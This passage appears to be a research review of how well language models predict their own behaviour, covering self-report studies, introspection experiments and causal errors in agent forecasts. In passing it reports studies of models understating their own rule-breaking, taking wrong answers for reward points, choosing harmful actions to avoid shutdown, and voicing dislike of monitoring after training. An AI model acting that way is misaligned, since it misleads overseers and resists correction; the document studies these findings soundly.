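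The frontier models were no better at reporting on themselves than the smaller ones. The estimated difference was +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### The flattering shift

Models gave more favourable estimates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the estimate by 7 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the parts they had planned.

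Questions about what a model would do and what a typical assistant would do seem to call for different kinds of answer. A model often answers the first with a policy, such as "I would not", and a rate of exactly zero, but estimates a frequency for the second. Describing the misconduct explicitly makes the denial stronger. For example, one Gemini model given a vague description predicted that it would take the wrong answer for extra points 75% of the time, but its estimate fell to zero when the description made the behaviour clear.

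The more flattering estimate can be the more accurate one. On the same evaluation, models given only the vague description put their own rate 2 points too low on average and the rate for agents in general 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, though, estimates of their own rate were 19 points too low and estimates of the general rate were 7 points too low. An agent that wants to know whether it is likely to break a rule should therefore ask how often AI agents break it in that situation.

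### Telling a separate predictor which model is acting

An agent that consults a separate predictor could try to clarify who "I" is by naming its model. Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict the exam accuracy of each of the six by name. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was +0.16 when the question named the model making the prediction and +0.15 when it named another. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, to make forecasts from the models' names alone. Its forecasts for different models were very similar and fitted the named model no better than the others.

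When the six models saw the exact exam questions, their forecasts about another model matched their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Reading a question probably starts the same processing as answering it, and some of the result ends up in the forecast. This could lead a predictor to treat the agent's "I" as itself, even after being told whom the "I" refers to. The result may not hold generally, because it comes from the researchers' development conditions, and a related advantage they saw there disappeared in the final test.

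A record of a model's past behaviour is more useful than its name for predicting what it will do. Given the same measured rates of a model's behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model better than the model predicted itself. In another comparison, models learned no more from their own record than from another model's. An agent's logs should therefore help any reader, even a different model.

### Models trained to predict themselves

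Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, got a more favourable result by training models for the task. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts and then asked it about properties of those answers. They asked, for example, "What would be the second character of your output?", whether the model would give an even number, and whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply immediately, without first writing out its answer to the original prompt. Training used 30,000 such questions, with the correct replies taken from the recorded answers.

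To find out whether the model had only learned from these examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same kind of data about the first. If the examples contained everything useful, the second model should predict the first model as well as the first model predicted itself. They then tested both on six datasets not used in this training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

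Binder and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. They then changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old in 21.7%. The researchers suspect that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u".

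The ability was limited. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, they still couldn't predict things that depend on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also didn't improve consistently on tests of situational awareness. Answering an agent's question about running a script is more like predicting the character's name than predicting the second letter, because the outcome depends on many steps.

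In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried the same comparison on behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. They looked for surprising responses to real prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own response.

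The training worked, but it gave no sign of special access. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about itself and on data about the other, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Both are much smaller than Llama 70B, and the weakest model in Binder's experiment also had almost no advantage in predicting itself, so the ability may depend on a model's size or general competence. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report internal signals, leaves open whether models without such training have any information about themselves that an outsider could not have.

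Binder and colleagues' result conflicts less with Blandfort and Pawar's than it seems to. Binder and colleagues asked models about single responses after training them to answer such questions, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without that training how often they behave a certain way across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its own rates only moved from +0.18 to +0.19. So a model can learn to predict its next answer without learning how it tends to behave.

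Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation, which they haven't tested directly. A single response takes shape in one pass through the network, so training may only need to connect the information in that pass to the question. A rate over many situations isn't present in any one pass, so the model would have to memorise it as a fact. They also consider the average behaviour of other models a stricter baseline than a second model trained on a limited set of examples. The choice of baseline is a fair point about rates, but it doesn't explain why Llama was 17 points better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's single responses.

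### Training on a model's own record

Models don't know their own rates, but one can try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their measured answers to questionnaires about behaviour. They tested whether a model could predict its bias towards saying yes, which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when doing so requires the word "yes" rather than "no". This bias differs a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI doesn't help much in predicting it.

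All four models' predictions improved on 40 categories of questions kept out of the training. The correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the training also changed the bias. The same parameters produce a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, so adjusting them to correct the description can also change the behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour.

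A developer could measure the model again after each round and retrain until its description and behaviour agree. Gemma's behaviour changed little, and the two nearly agreed after one round. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes its old behaviour, although their figures show a closer match with the new behaviour (0.93) than with the old (0.74).

Part of the apparent gain can also come from a model becoming more like other models. On demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But the average of other models also predicted Gemma better after training, by 0.12, leaving a gain of 0.29 in knowledge specific to Gemma. There was no general improvement across the other evaluations.

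A separate predictor should avoid most of this difficulty. Training it on an agent's logs does not change the agent's parameters, so the logs still describe the same system. The agent's behaviour would change only in response to the forecasts, and new logs would show that change.

### Detecting altered internal states

Other research tests whether a model has any access to what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its internal activity, added the pattern for a concept, and asked whether the model noticed anything. In one trial, the pattern came from text in capital letters. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

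In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54% of coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

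Three further experiments support this. When the researchers put the right word into the conversation beforehand, correct naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often at the later layers. Qwen also gave correct names later in the reply than wrong ones, which suggests that the continuing injection gradually pushed it towards the word.

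Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, it said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still find more detection at such layers than these false claims can explain.

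*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that information about an injected concept does reach the model's reports. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that a concept had been injected, but its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when given a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible. False reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to name it, whether or not the model recognises it. This objection is hard to rule out when the test is whether the model names the concept.

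Models may also have more of this ability than they normally show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light training brought detection to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% for new concepts. But an agent that notices a disturbance in its current processing learns nothing about how often it breaks rules or whether it has a server's password, so this research gives little reason to expect a better answer to the script question.

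### Why predictors might come to model themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a blog post, argues on theoretical grounds that good predictors will eventually learn who they are. It begins with games. A chess player who has left a piece undefended may move quickly and look relaxed so that the opponent doesn't look for a mistake, which requires thinking about how the opponent sees them. Post-training puts a language model in a similar position, since it must model what the user expects from the assistant in order to please the user. As models act more through tools, their outputs also change what they see next, so a model that predicts its future observations well must predict its own actions.

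The post uses this to define actions without mentioning a reward. An action is roughly a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it reliably leads to grabbing the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". By the post's own account, this doesn't yet cover ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

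The argument gives a reason to expect some kind of self-model, but not necessarily an accurate model of one particular system. Most users' expectations are about AI assistants in general, and a model could meet them with the generic picture that Blandfort and Pawar found. They point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Training on long tasks with tools might, because a model that overestimates its abilities would fail more often. In that case, frontier models should have more accurate self-models, but measurements so far haven't shown this.

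For a separate predictor, the argument is weaker still. A base model learned from text that people wrote without any influence from its predictions. If developers kept training it on the results of actions that an agent chose with its help, its predictions would help cause what it has to predict. It could then predict better by modeling the agent, and perhaps its own influence on the agent.

### Changing the stated identity

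If what a model's "I" refers to is partly open, the prompt can help settle it. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a scenario where an AI assistant has a goal and must choose between a harmful action and being shut down. According to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, changing the description of what the AI is affected its choice about as much as changing its goal did. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also credits the paper with showing that the way a prompt frames a model's identity can influence its behaviour and self-reports.

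In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 preferred descriptions of itself as a mechanical process or tool, while Claude models preferred to be agents with consistent intentions. The blog post suggests that developers may have trained GPT models to play down their own agency. If so, a model's account of itself could become less reliable as its abilities grow, but the preference alone doesn't show whether the account is false.

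The effect also appears in ordinary coding tasks, not just in choices about shutdown. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave coding models a librarian's identity in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the conversation. One model changed its coding behaviour to suit the role, but another didn't. An agent could therefore decline or hedge on a task because of a harmless-looking description, and a predictor that knew only the task would not foresee it.

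Training can have similar effects. After Hao and Ho trained models to identify with their parameters, the models ranked their parameters first 74 percentage points more often when only some features could carry over to a new deployment. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models to claim consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a dislike of monitoring, though neither appeared in the training text. The change was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models.

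A description of who is acting can therefore change the action as well as the forecast. If a developer asks a model what it would do under one system prompt and then deploys it under another, the forecast may describe a somewhat different agent. A separate predictor avoids this problem because describing the agent to it doesn't change the agent. But it must be given the agent's actual instructions, since two agents built on the same model can behave differently.

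## What the predictor infers from an action it is told about

When a system administrator writes "I ran the clean-up script", a reader can guess that nobody was using the database and that the old log files could be deleted, because administrators usually check both first. The sentence also suggests that the writer had permission to run the script and knew what it does. Text predictors infer such things too, and these inferences are mostly correct for the people who wrote the training text, but an AI agent that asks about the same action may not have checked anything.

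Statisticians distinguish between seeing that something happened and making it happen. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. If a farmer runs it for longer in the dry months, the days on which it ran for ten minutes come mostly from those months. The share of these days with a slippery pavement therefore reflects the dry weather as well as the sprinkler. This share is the conditional probability $P(\text{slippery} \mid d)$, where $d$ is the running time. To find out what the sprinkler itself does, the farmer has to set it to ten minutes whatever the season. This intervention gives $P(\text{slippery} \mid do(d))$. The seasons keep their ordinary probabilities because setting the sprinkler doesn't affect the season.

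### Two errors in one forecast

Let $a$ be the action in an agent's query and $o$ the outcome. The prompt leaves out some of the circumstances $s$, such as whether anyone is using the database, and it may also leave out the actor $h$, who needs a separate symbol here. The predictor has to average over both:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_{s,h} P(o \mid a, s, h)\,P(s, h \mid a).$$

The agent already knows who will act. If $h^*$ is the agent, the answer it needs is

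$$P(o \mid do(a), h^*) = \sum_{s} P(o \mid a, s, h^*)\,P(s \mid h^*).$$

Both formulas treat the information in the prompt as known. Each weight in the predictor's formula is the product of $P(h \mid a)$ and $P(s \mid a, h)$, and either factor can cause an error. $P(h \mid a)$ is a guess at who would take such an action. If it favours people over AI agents, the forecast is about the wrong actor. $P(s \mid a, h)$ is a guess at the circumstances in which that actor would take the action. The agent needs $P(s \mid h^*)$, the probability of those circumstances without conditioning on the action. If the two differ, the forecast assumes the wrong circumstances.

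Some invented numbers show how the errors combine. Suppose the database is idle half of the time, and administrators run the script nine times as often when it is idle as when it is busy. For an administrator, the script always works on an idle database and works half of the time on a busy one. For the agent, which can't type a password or step in when something hangs, the figures are 60% and 10%. The forecast of success then depends on what the predictor assumes:

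| Assumed actor | Database idle in 90% of cases, as when administrators choose the moment | Database idle in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 95% | 75% |
| Agent | 55% | 35% |

The correct answer is 35%, and a predictor that makes both errors gives 95%. Telling it that an agent is acting would lower the forecast to 55% if the forecast still assumed that the agent had picked a good moment. In this example both errors make the forecast too optimistic, but an error about the actor can also make it too pessimistic.

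A predictor can treat the action as an intervention and still use what the agent knows. If the agent has found the database idle, that observation belongs in the prompt and should raise the forecast. Once the prompt contains all the agent's reasons, the agent's considering the action is no further evidence about the database.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example of inferring the wrong circumstances from an action. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

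Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the expert opens. Since the expert never makes a mistake, the choice reveals where the prize is: $P(\theta \mid a)$ is 1 for $\theta = a$ and 0 for the other box. The model's forecast is therefore

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1.$$

This is correct as long as the expert is playing. Now an agent that has no idea where the prize is considers box 1 and asks what will happen. The model is certain of a prize. It is equally certain if the agent asks about box 2, so the forecasts don't help the agent choose. When the choice is an intervention, the prize keeps its original probabilities:

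$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The only change is from $P(\theta \mid a)$ to $P(\theta)$. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion, because a system that chooses its actions by predicting an expert treats its own choice as evidence about facts it never observed. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, since the expert never opens the wrong box in them.

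The records also can't show whether intervening is the right correction. If an assistant put the prize into whichever box the player had just chosen, the records would look the same, and a forecast of certain success would be correct. Predicting the result of an intervention requires information about which facts were settled before the action and which the action influences.

The error can build up over a series of actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert picked the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that didn't know the best arm played 20 rounds in each run, choosing each arm as often as it expected the expert to. When it treated its past choices as evidence about which arm was best, it settled on the best arm in one of three runs.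 In another, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

The probabilities in the example explain why the imitator got stuck. The expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is the best one than if it is not, so each time the imitator chooses arm 3, it multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six. A round without a payout should reduce these odds to a third of their previous value, because the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. Together, the two effects double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 every time it chooses that arm and loses. If it counted only the results, each loss would make it less confident.

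A language model that reads a long log of an agent's actions is in a similar position. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a person writes the first word, $u$, and the third, $w$, while the model writes the second, $m$. To work out what the person has in mind, again written $\theta$, the model should use only the person's words:

$$P(\theta \mid u, do(m), w) \propto P(\theta)\,P(u \mid \theta)\,P(w \mid \theta, u, m).$$

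Ordinary text prediction includes a further factor, $P(m \mid \theta, u)$, as if the person had written the second word too. In an agent's log, each command the agent tried would count as evidence from someone who knew what they were doing. The predictor may then assign a higher probability of success to a third attempt at the same repair because the agent has already tried it twice.

### A player who wastes a good start

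In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a related error about who is acting, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The predictor makes this error when it judges an action by what typical actors in the training data would do next, although this agent would do something different.

Their example is a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so the best plan is to play them. A sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other sequences lose.

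Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player has a one in four chance of adding two more, so $P(\text{win} \mid \text{diamond}) = 1/4$, while $P(\text{win} \mid \text{heart}) = 1/2$. A common way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict what a winner would do and then do that. By Bayes' rule, the first card of a winning player is a diamond with probability

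$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The agent therefore starts with the worse card two times out of three. But if it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because nobody in the data won with a diamond in any other way. It would win every game it began with a diamond, yet it avoids this start because random players usually lose after it.

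No fact about the game is hidden, so the mistake is entirely about the actor. A larger model or more games wouldn't change the result, since one third is the right answer for random players. An agent that asks a separate predictor about each card and plays the card with the better forecast would do even worse, because it would compare 1/4 with 1/2 and always play a heart.

Something similar could happen in practical work. Many people who start rewriting an old program from scratch give up halfway, so a predictor that has read about their attempts may advise against a rewrite even if the agent would finish it. The predictor can also be too optimistic when the people who usually take an action are more capable than the agent. For example, if the person who restarts a database by hand after noticing a stalled script is typically an experienced administrator, the predictor may expect the restart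 to go better than it would for the agent.

### When the errors disappear

If the prize's location is in the predictor's input, conditioning and intervening give the same forecast, because the choice of box adds no information about $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues write this as $P(o \mid \theta, a) = P(o \mid \theta, do(a))$. They expect the error to be small in many practical settings, because the observations often contain enough information to identify the situation. For example, an agent might paste in the script, the current load on the database and the policy on old logs, which leaves little for the predictor to infer. The error is likely to be large when the prompt is ambiguous or contains little information, and the agent can't find out more before it acts.

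The predictor's inferences about the circumstances also stay correct if people's choices don't depend on those circumstances. People don't choose whether to list the files in a folder based on what it contains, so listing them is poor evidence of its contents. An irreversible action is much stronger evidence about the circumstances, because people usually check them first. The forecast is therefore likely to be worst for actions where a mistake does the most harm, such as deleting a folder that holds the only copy of its files.

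The error about the actor disappears when the outcome doesn't depend on who acts, or when the query specifies everything the actor will do. In the card game, the predictor correctly gives a plan of three diamonds a probability of 1, since no later choice is left to guess. An agent can also specify a short sequence of commands in full, but not a task that takes a day, because its later actions depend on what it finds along the way. The prompt can instead describe the agent, but Blandfort and Pawar's experiments showed that a model's name alone hardly improves forecasts of its behaviour.

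### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose to remove self-delusion during training with a method they call counterfactual teaching. The system predicts what an expert would do next, takes its own action, and then learns what the expert would have done in its place. The expert has to know the hidden facts and be available throughout. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because if the system opens a different box from the expert in the recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and a recording of another game may come from a case with the prize elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and most of the text a language model learns from is made up of such recordings.

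The remedy that Douglas and colleagues study needs no expert. The predictor acts, observes what really happens, and learns from the results. In the box game, an agent that chooses without knowing where the prize is will find it half of the time, so a predictor trained on its games learns the correct forecast of one half. In general, if the hidden facts $s$ have no influence on the agent's actions, the results follow

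$$Q(o \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(o \mid a, s)\,P(s),$$

which is the forecast for an intervention. This requires real outcomes from cases in which chance has set the hidden facts afresh. It doesn't require anyone to observe those facts.

For predictor-policy incoherence, they repeatedly replace a policy $\pi$ with the actions it takes in the games it wins:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_{\pi}(a \mid s, \text{win}).$$

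They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy, and that the gap between the policy and the same policy conditioned on winning shrinks to zero. With a single decision, each round multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of winning and then rescales, so the probability gradually concentrates on the actions most likely to win. For longer games, they work backwards from the last move. Once the later moves are good, the forecasts for earlier moves describe a player who will play well from then on.

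In the card game, the probability that the agent opens with a diamond is initially 1/3. It rises to 1/2 after one round of retraining on the agent's winning games, then to 2/3 and 4/5 after two more rounds. A separate predictor that only makes forecasts could learn faster. If it were trained on all of this agent's games, including the losses, it would learn after a single round that opening with a diamond always wins.

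The proof assumes a game of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, a known starting state, and a single reward at the end that the player either gets or doesn't. The player must see the current state, and the first policy must give every action some chance in every state. The proof also assumes that the predictor learns the exact probabilities each time.

The requirement that every action has some chance of being taken is the hardest one for a cautious agent to meet. An agent that always picks the card with the better forecast never plays a diamond, so the predictor can't learn from its logs that diamonds would win, however many times it trains on them. An agent that works on a company's servers would have to run some scripts it has good reason to avoid, so it would need a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

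Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with small Decision Transformers, models that take a game as a sequence and predict the next move given a target result. In one experiment, the model had to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches into the right positions. Ten positions were the same in every game, while the other five changed and only the experts in the training data knew them. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches, and it then expected the lock to open after its own guesses too.

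The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a forecast matches the true probabilities and grows as the forecast moves away from them. A predictor that is certain of an event with a true probability of one quarter scores 1.39. Retraining reduced the model's error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining corrected the model's overconfidence about the code but couldn't supply the code itself. A model trained only on random play opened just 0.05% of the locks, so the expert games were still useful.

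In the other experiment, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. Two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

However, the gap between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions for a winner didn't shrink steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees a smaller gap only in the limit, but the experiment shows only that play improved, not that the predictor became more coherent.

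Both experiments used one model as both predictor and agent. When the two are separate, the agent improves only if it follows the corrected forecasts. Its logs remain useful only while the agent stays the same. If a developer replaces the agent's model, what the predictor has learned is about the old model.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might keep the errors on purpose. A system that is wrong about what it can influence, or about how well it would carry out a complicated plan, is less able to pursue a harmful plan. But if an agent relies on forecasts to avoid doing damage, the same errors could make it worse at avoiding it.

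### Evidence from language models

Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work, and direct tests of either error are still rare. The closest to a direct test for wrong circumstances comes from marketing research. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised November 2025), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer who sees a grocery product at a given price. They used 40 products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price.

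Raising the price led the model to change other facts that should have stayed the same. It filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for the competing product. These prices tend to move together in shops, so a high price is good evidence about the others. But someone who wants to know the effect of raising one price needs the other facts to stay the same. The model's simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell, whereas in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted a product as it became more expensive.

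Gui and Toubia then told the model that the price had been drawn at random. The average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 0.53 to 0.40, and the other GPT models they tested improved by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also told the model that it was an expert predicting what a customer would do, whereas the old one had told it that it was the customer. Part of the gain could come from this move to the third person, which would be relevant to an agent that calls itself "I".

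Describing the customer's age, income and other traits improved the predictions at first, but beyond a certain point adding more traits made them worse. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a far stricter rule than real shoppers follow. This suggests that an agent should state how the action came about as well as list facts. For example, it could say that a planning program generated the action and that nobody has checked whether the database is idle. Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence in an agent's queries.

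The closest evidence about the wrong actor comes from experiments with planted mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

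The models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. This fits the idea that a predictor infers from the record what kind of author it is continuing. An author who got many sums wrong is probably careless, even if the system now answering is not.

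The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for being right rather than for continuing the text plausibly, or because the models work out each turn without looking back at their old answers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that models that lose track of such a sum can still keep a count that goes up by one each turn, so the difficulty of each step also matters.

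Other experiments concern models that treat their own output as evidence. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then writes as if that were known. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into earlier turns of a conversation, either as the assistant's answers or as the user's suggestions. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding. In smaller models, it fell by at least a further 14% when repeated mistakes rose from one to five. But models also defer to users and copy earlier text, so these results don't isolate self-delusion.

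In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner comparison. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. They sometimes added advice supposedly from another model. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The model changed its answer in 13% of cases when the first answer was shown and 33% when it was hidden.

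This looks like self-delusion, but the effect vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. A predictor that assumes every answer comes from somebody knowledgeable should give weight to another model's answer too. Gemma seems instead to have been sticking to its own earlier statement. It was not merely copying, because in an easy task it usually corrected a visible answer that was wrong.

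Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a test in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that closely resembles the slot machine of Ortega and colleagues. They showed Gemma 2 models a history of choices and rewards in which one action occurred many times. They had generated the history at random, so an action's frequency was no evidence of its quality. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards, compared with 14% for the model with 27 billion.

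The larger model instead settled early on the best action it had tried, leaving about a third of the ten actions untested. When the researchers had it work through a standard method for choosing between actions, it calculated the right choice in 87% of cases but often took the best action it had already tried. A predictor that reads such a plan and assumes the agent will follow it would again be describing an agent that behaves differently from the real one.

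Training on their own actions helps language models too, but only partly. In the small Gemma model, reinforcement learning cut the share of frequent actions from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the share stayed high after many more. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers didn't solve their problem. Adding synthetic mistakes to the training conversations improved performance in bad contexts by 43 to 60% compared with the ordinary version. The situations covered in training therefore seem to matter as much as whether the model learns from its own actions.

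Retraining can also undermine the condition that the agent keeps trying every option. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on slot-machine tasks, either by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning. The trained models earned more on average than the untrained ones and did about as well as standard algorithms, but they were more likely to stop exploring too soon and fail badly. Their logs would contain little of the data about abandoned options that a predictor would need to correct a mistaken forecast.

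Planning and forecasting with the same parameters may also make the forecasts worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained to act as assistants predict ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, and that further training on text prediction didn't fully restore the ability. A model that does both could become a better agent while losing some of its knowledge of what usually happens. A developer who gives the predictor its own parameters can train it on the agent's logs only to forecast, without rewarding it for acting well.

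## Estimating whether the agent will succeed and how long it will take

Before an agent starts a task, it needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed and how long it will take. An agent that overestimates its chance of success starts work it should have left alone, and one that overestimates the time passes over work it could have done. For example, an agent with ten minutes for the clean-up script won't run it if it estimates fifteen, even if six would be enough. An experimenter can score both estimates against what the agent then does. The direction of the errors also helps to test explanations of how the predictor makes these estimates. If it bases them on how long people take, the time estimates should be too long. Its estimates of success should be too high if they assume the agent has hidden knowledge, and too low if they assume it will give up halfway, as people might.

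### Predicting success before and during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python problems. Before writing any code, a model had to state its chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The model then attempted the problem in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the problem first and base its estimate on the solution.

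Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the predicted chance of solving problem $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. The model's overconfidence over $N$ problems is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i).$$

Every model was overconfident. The error shrank steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the other two families. Most models still gave higher estimates, on average, to the problems they could solve than to those they couldn't, so the estimates partly reflected relative difficulty.

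In a second experiment, each model played a contractor who was offered nine jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar, so a job with a chance of success $p$ was worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average, and the model should have accepted only if $p$ was above one half. The models could solve the problems in half of the jobs. Earlier jobs and their results stayed in the conversation, and the instructions included a statement that a failed job was a sign of overconfidence.

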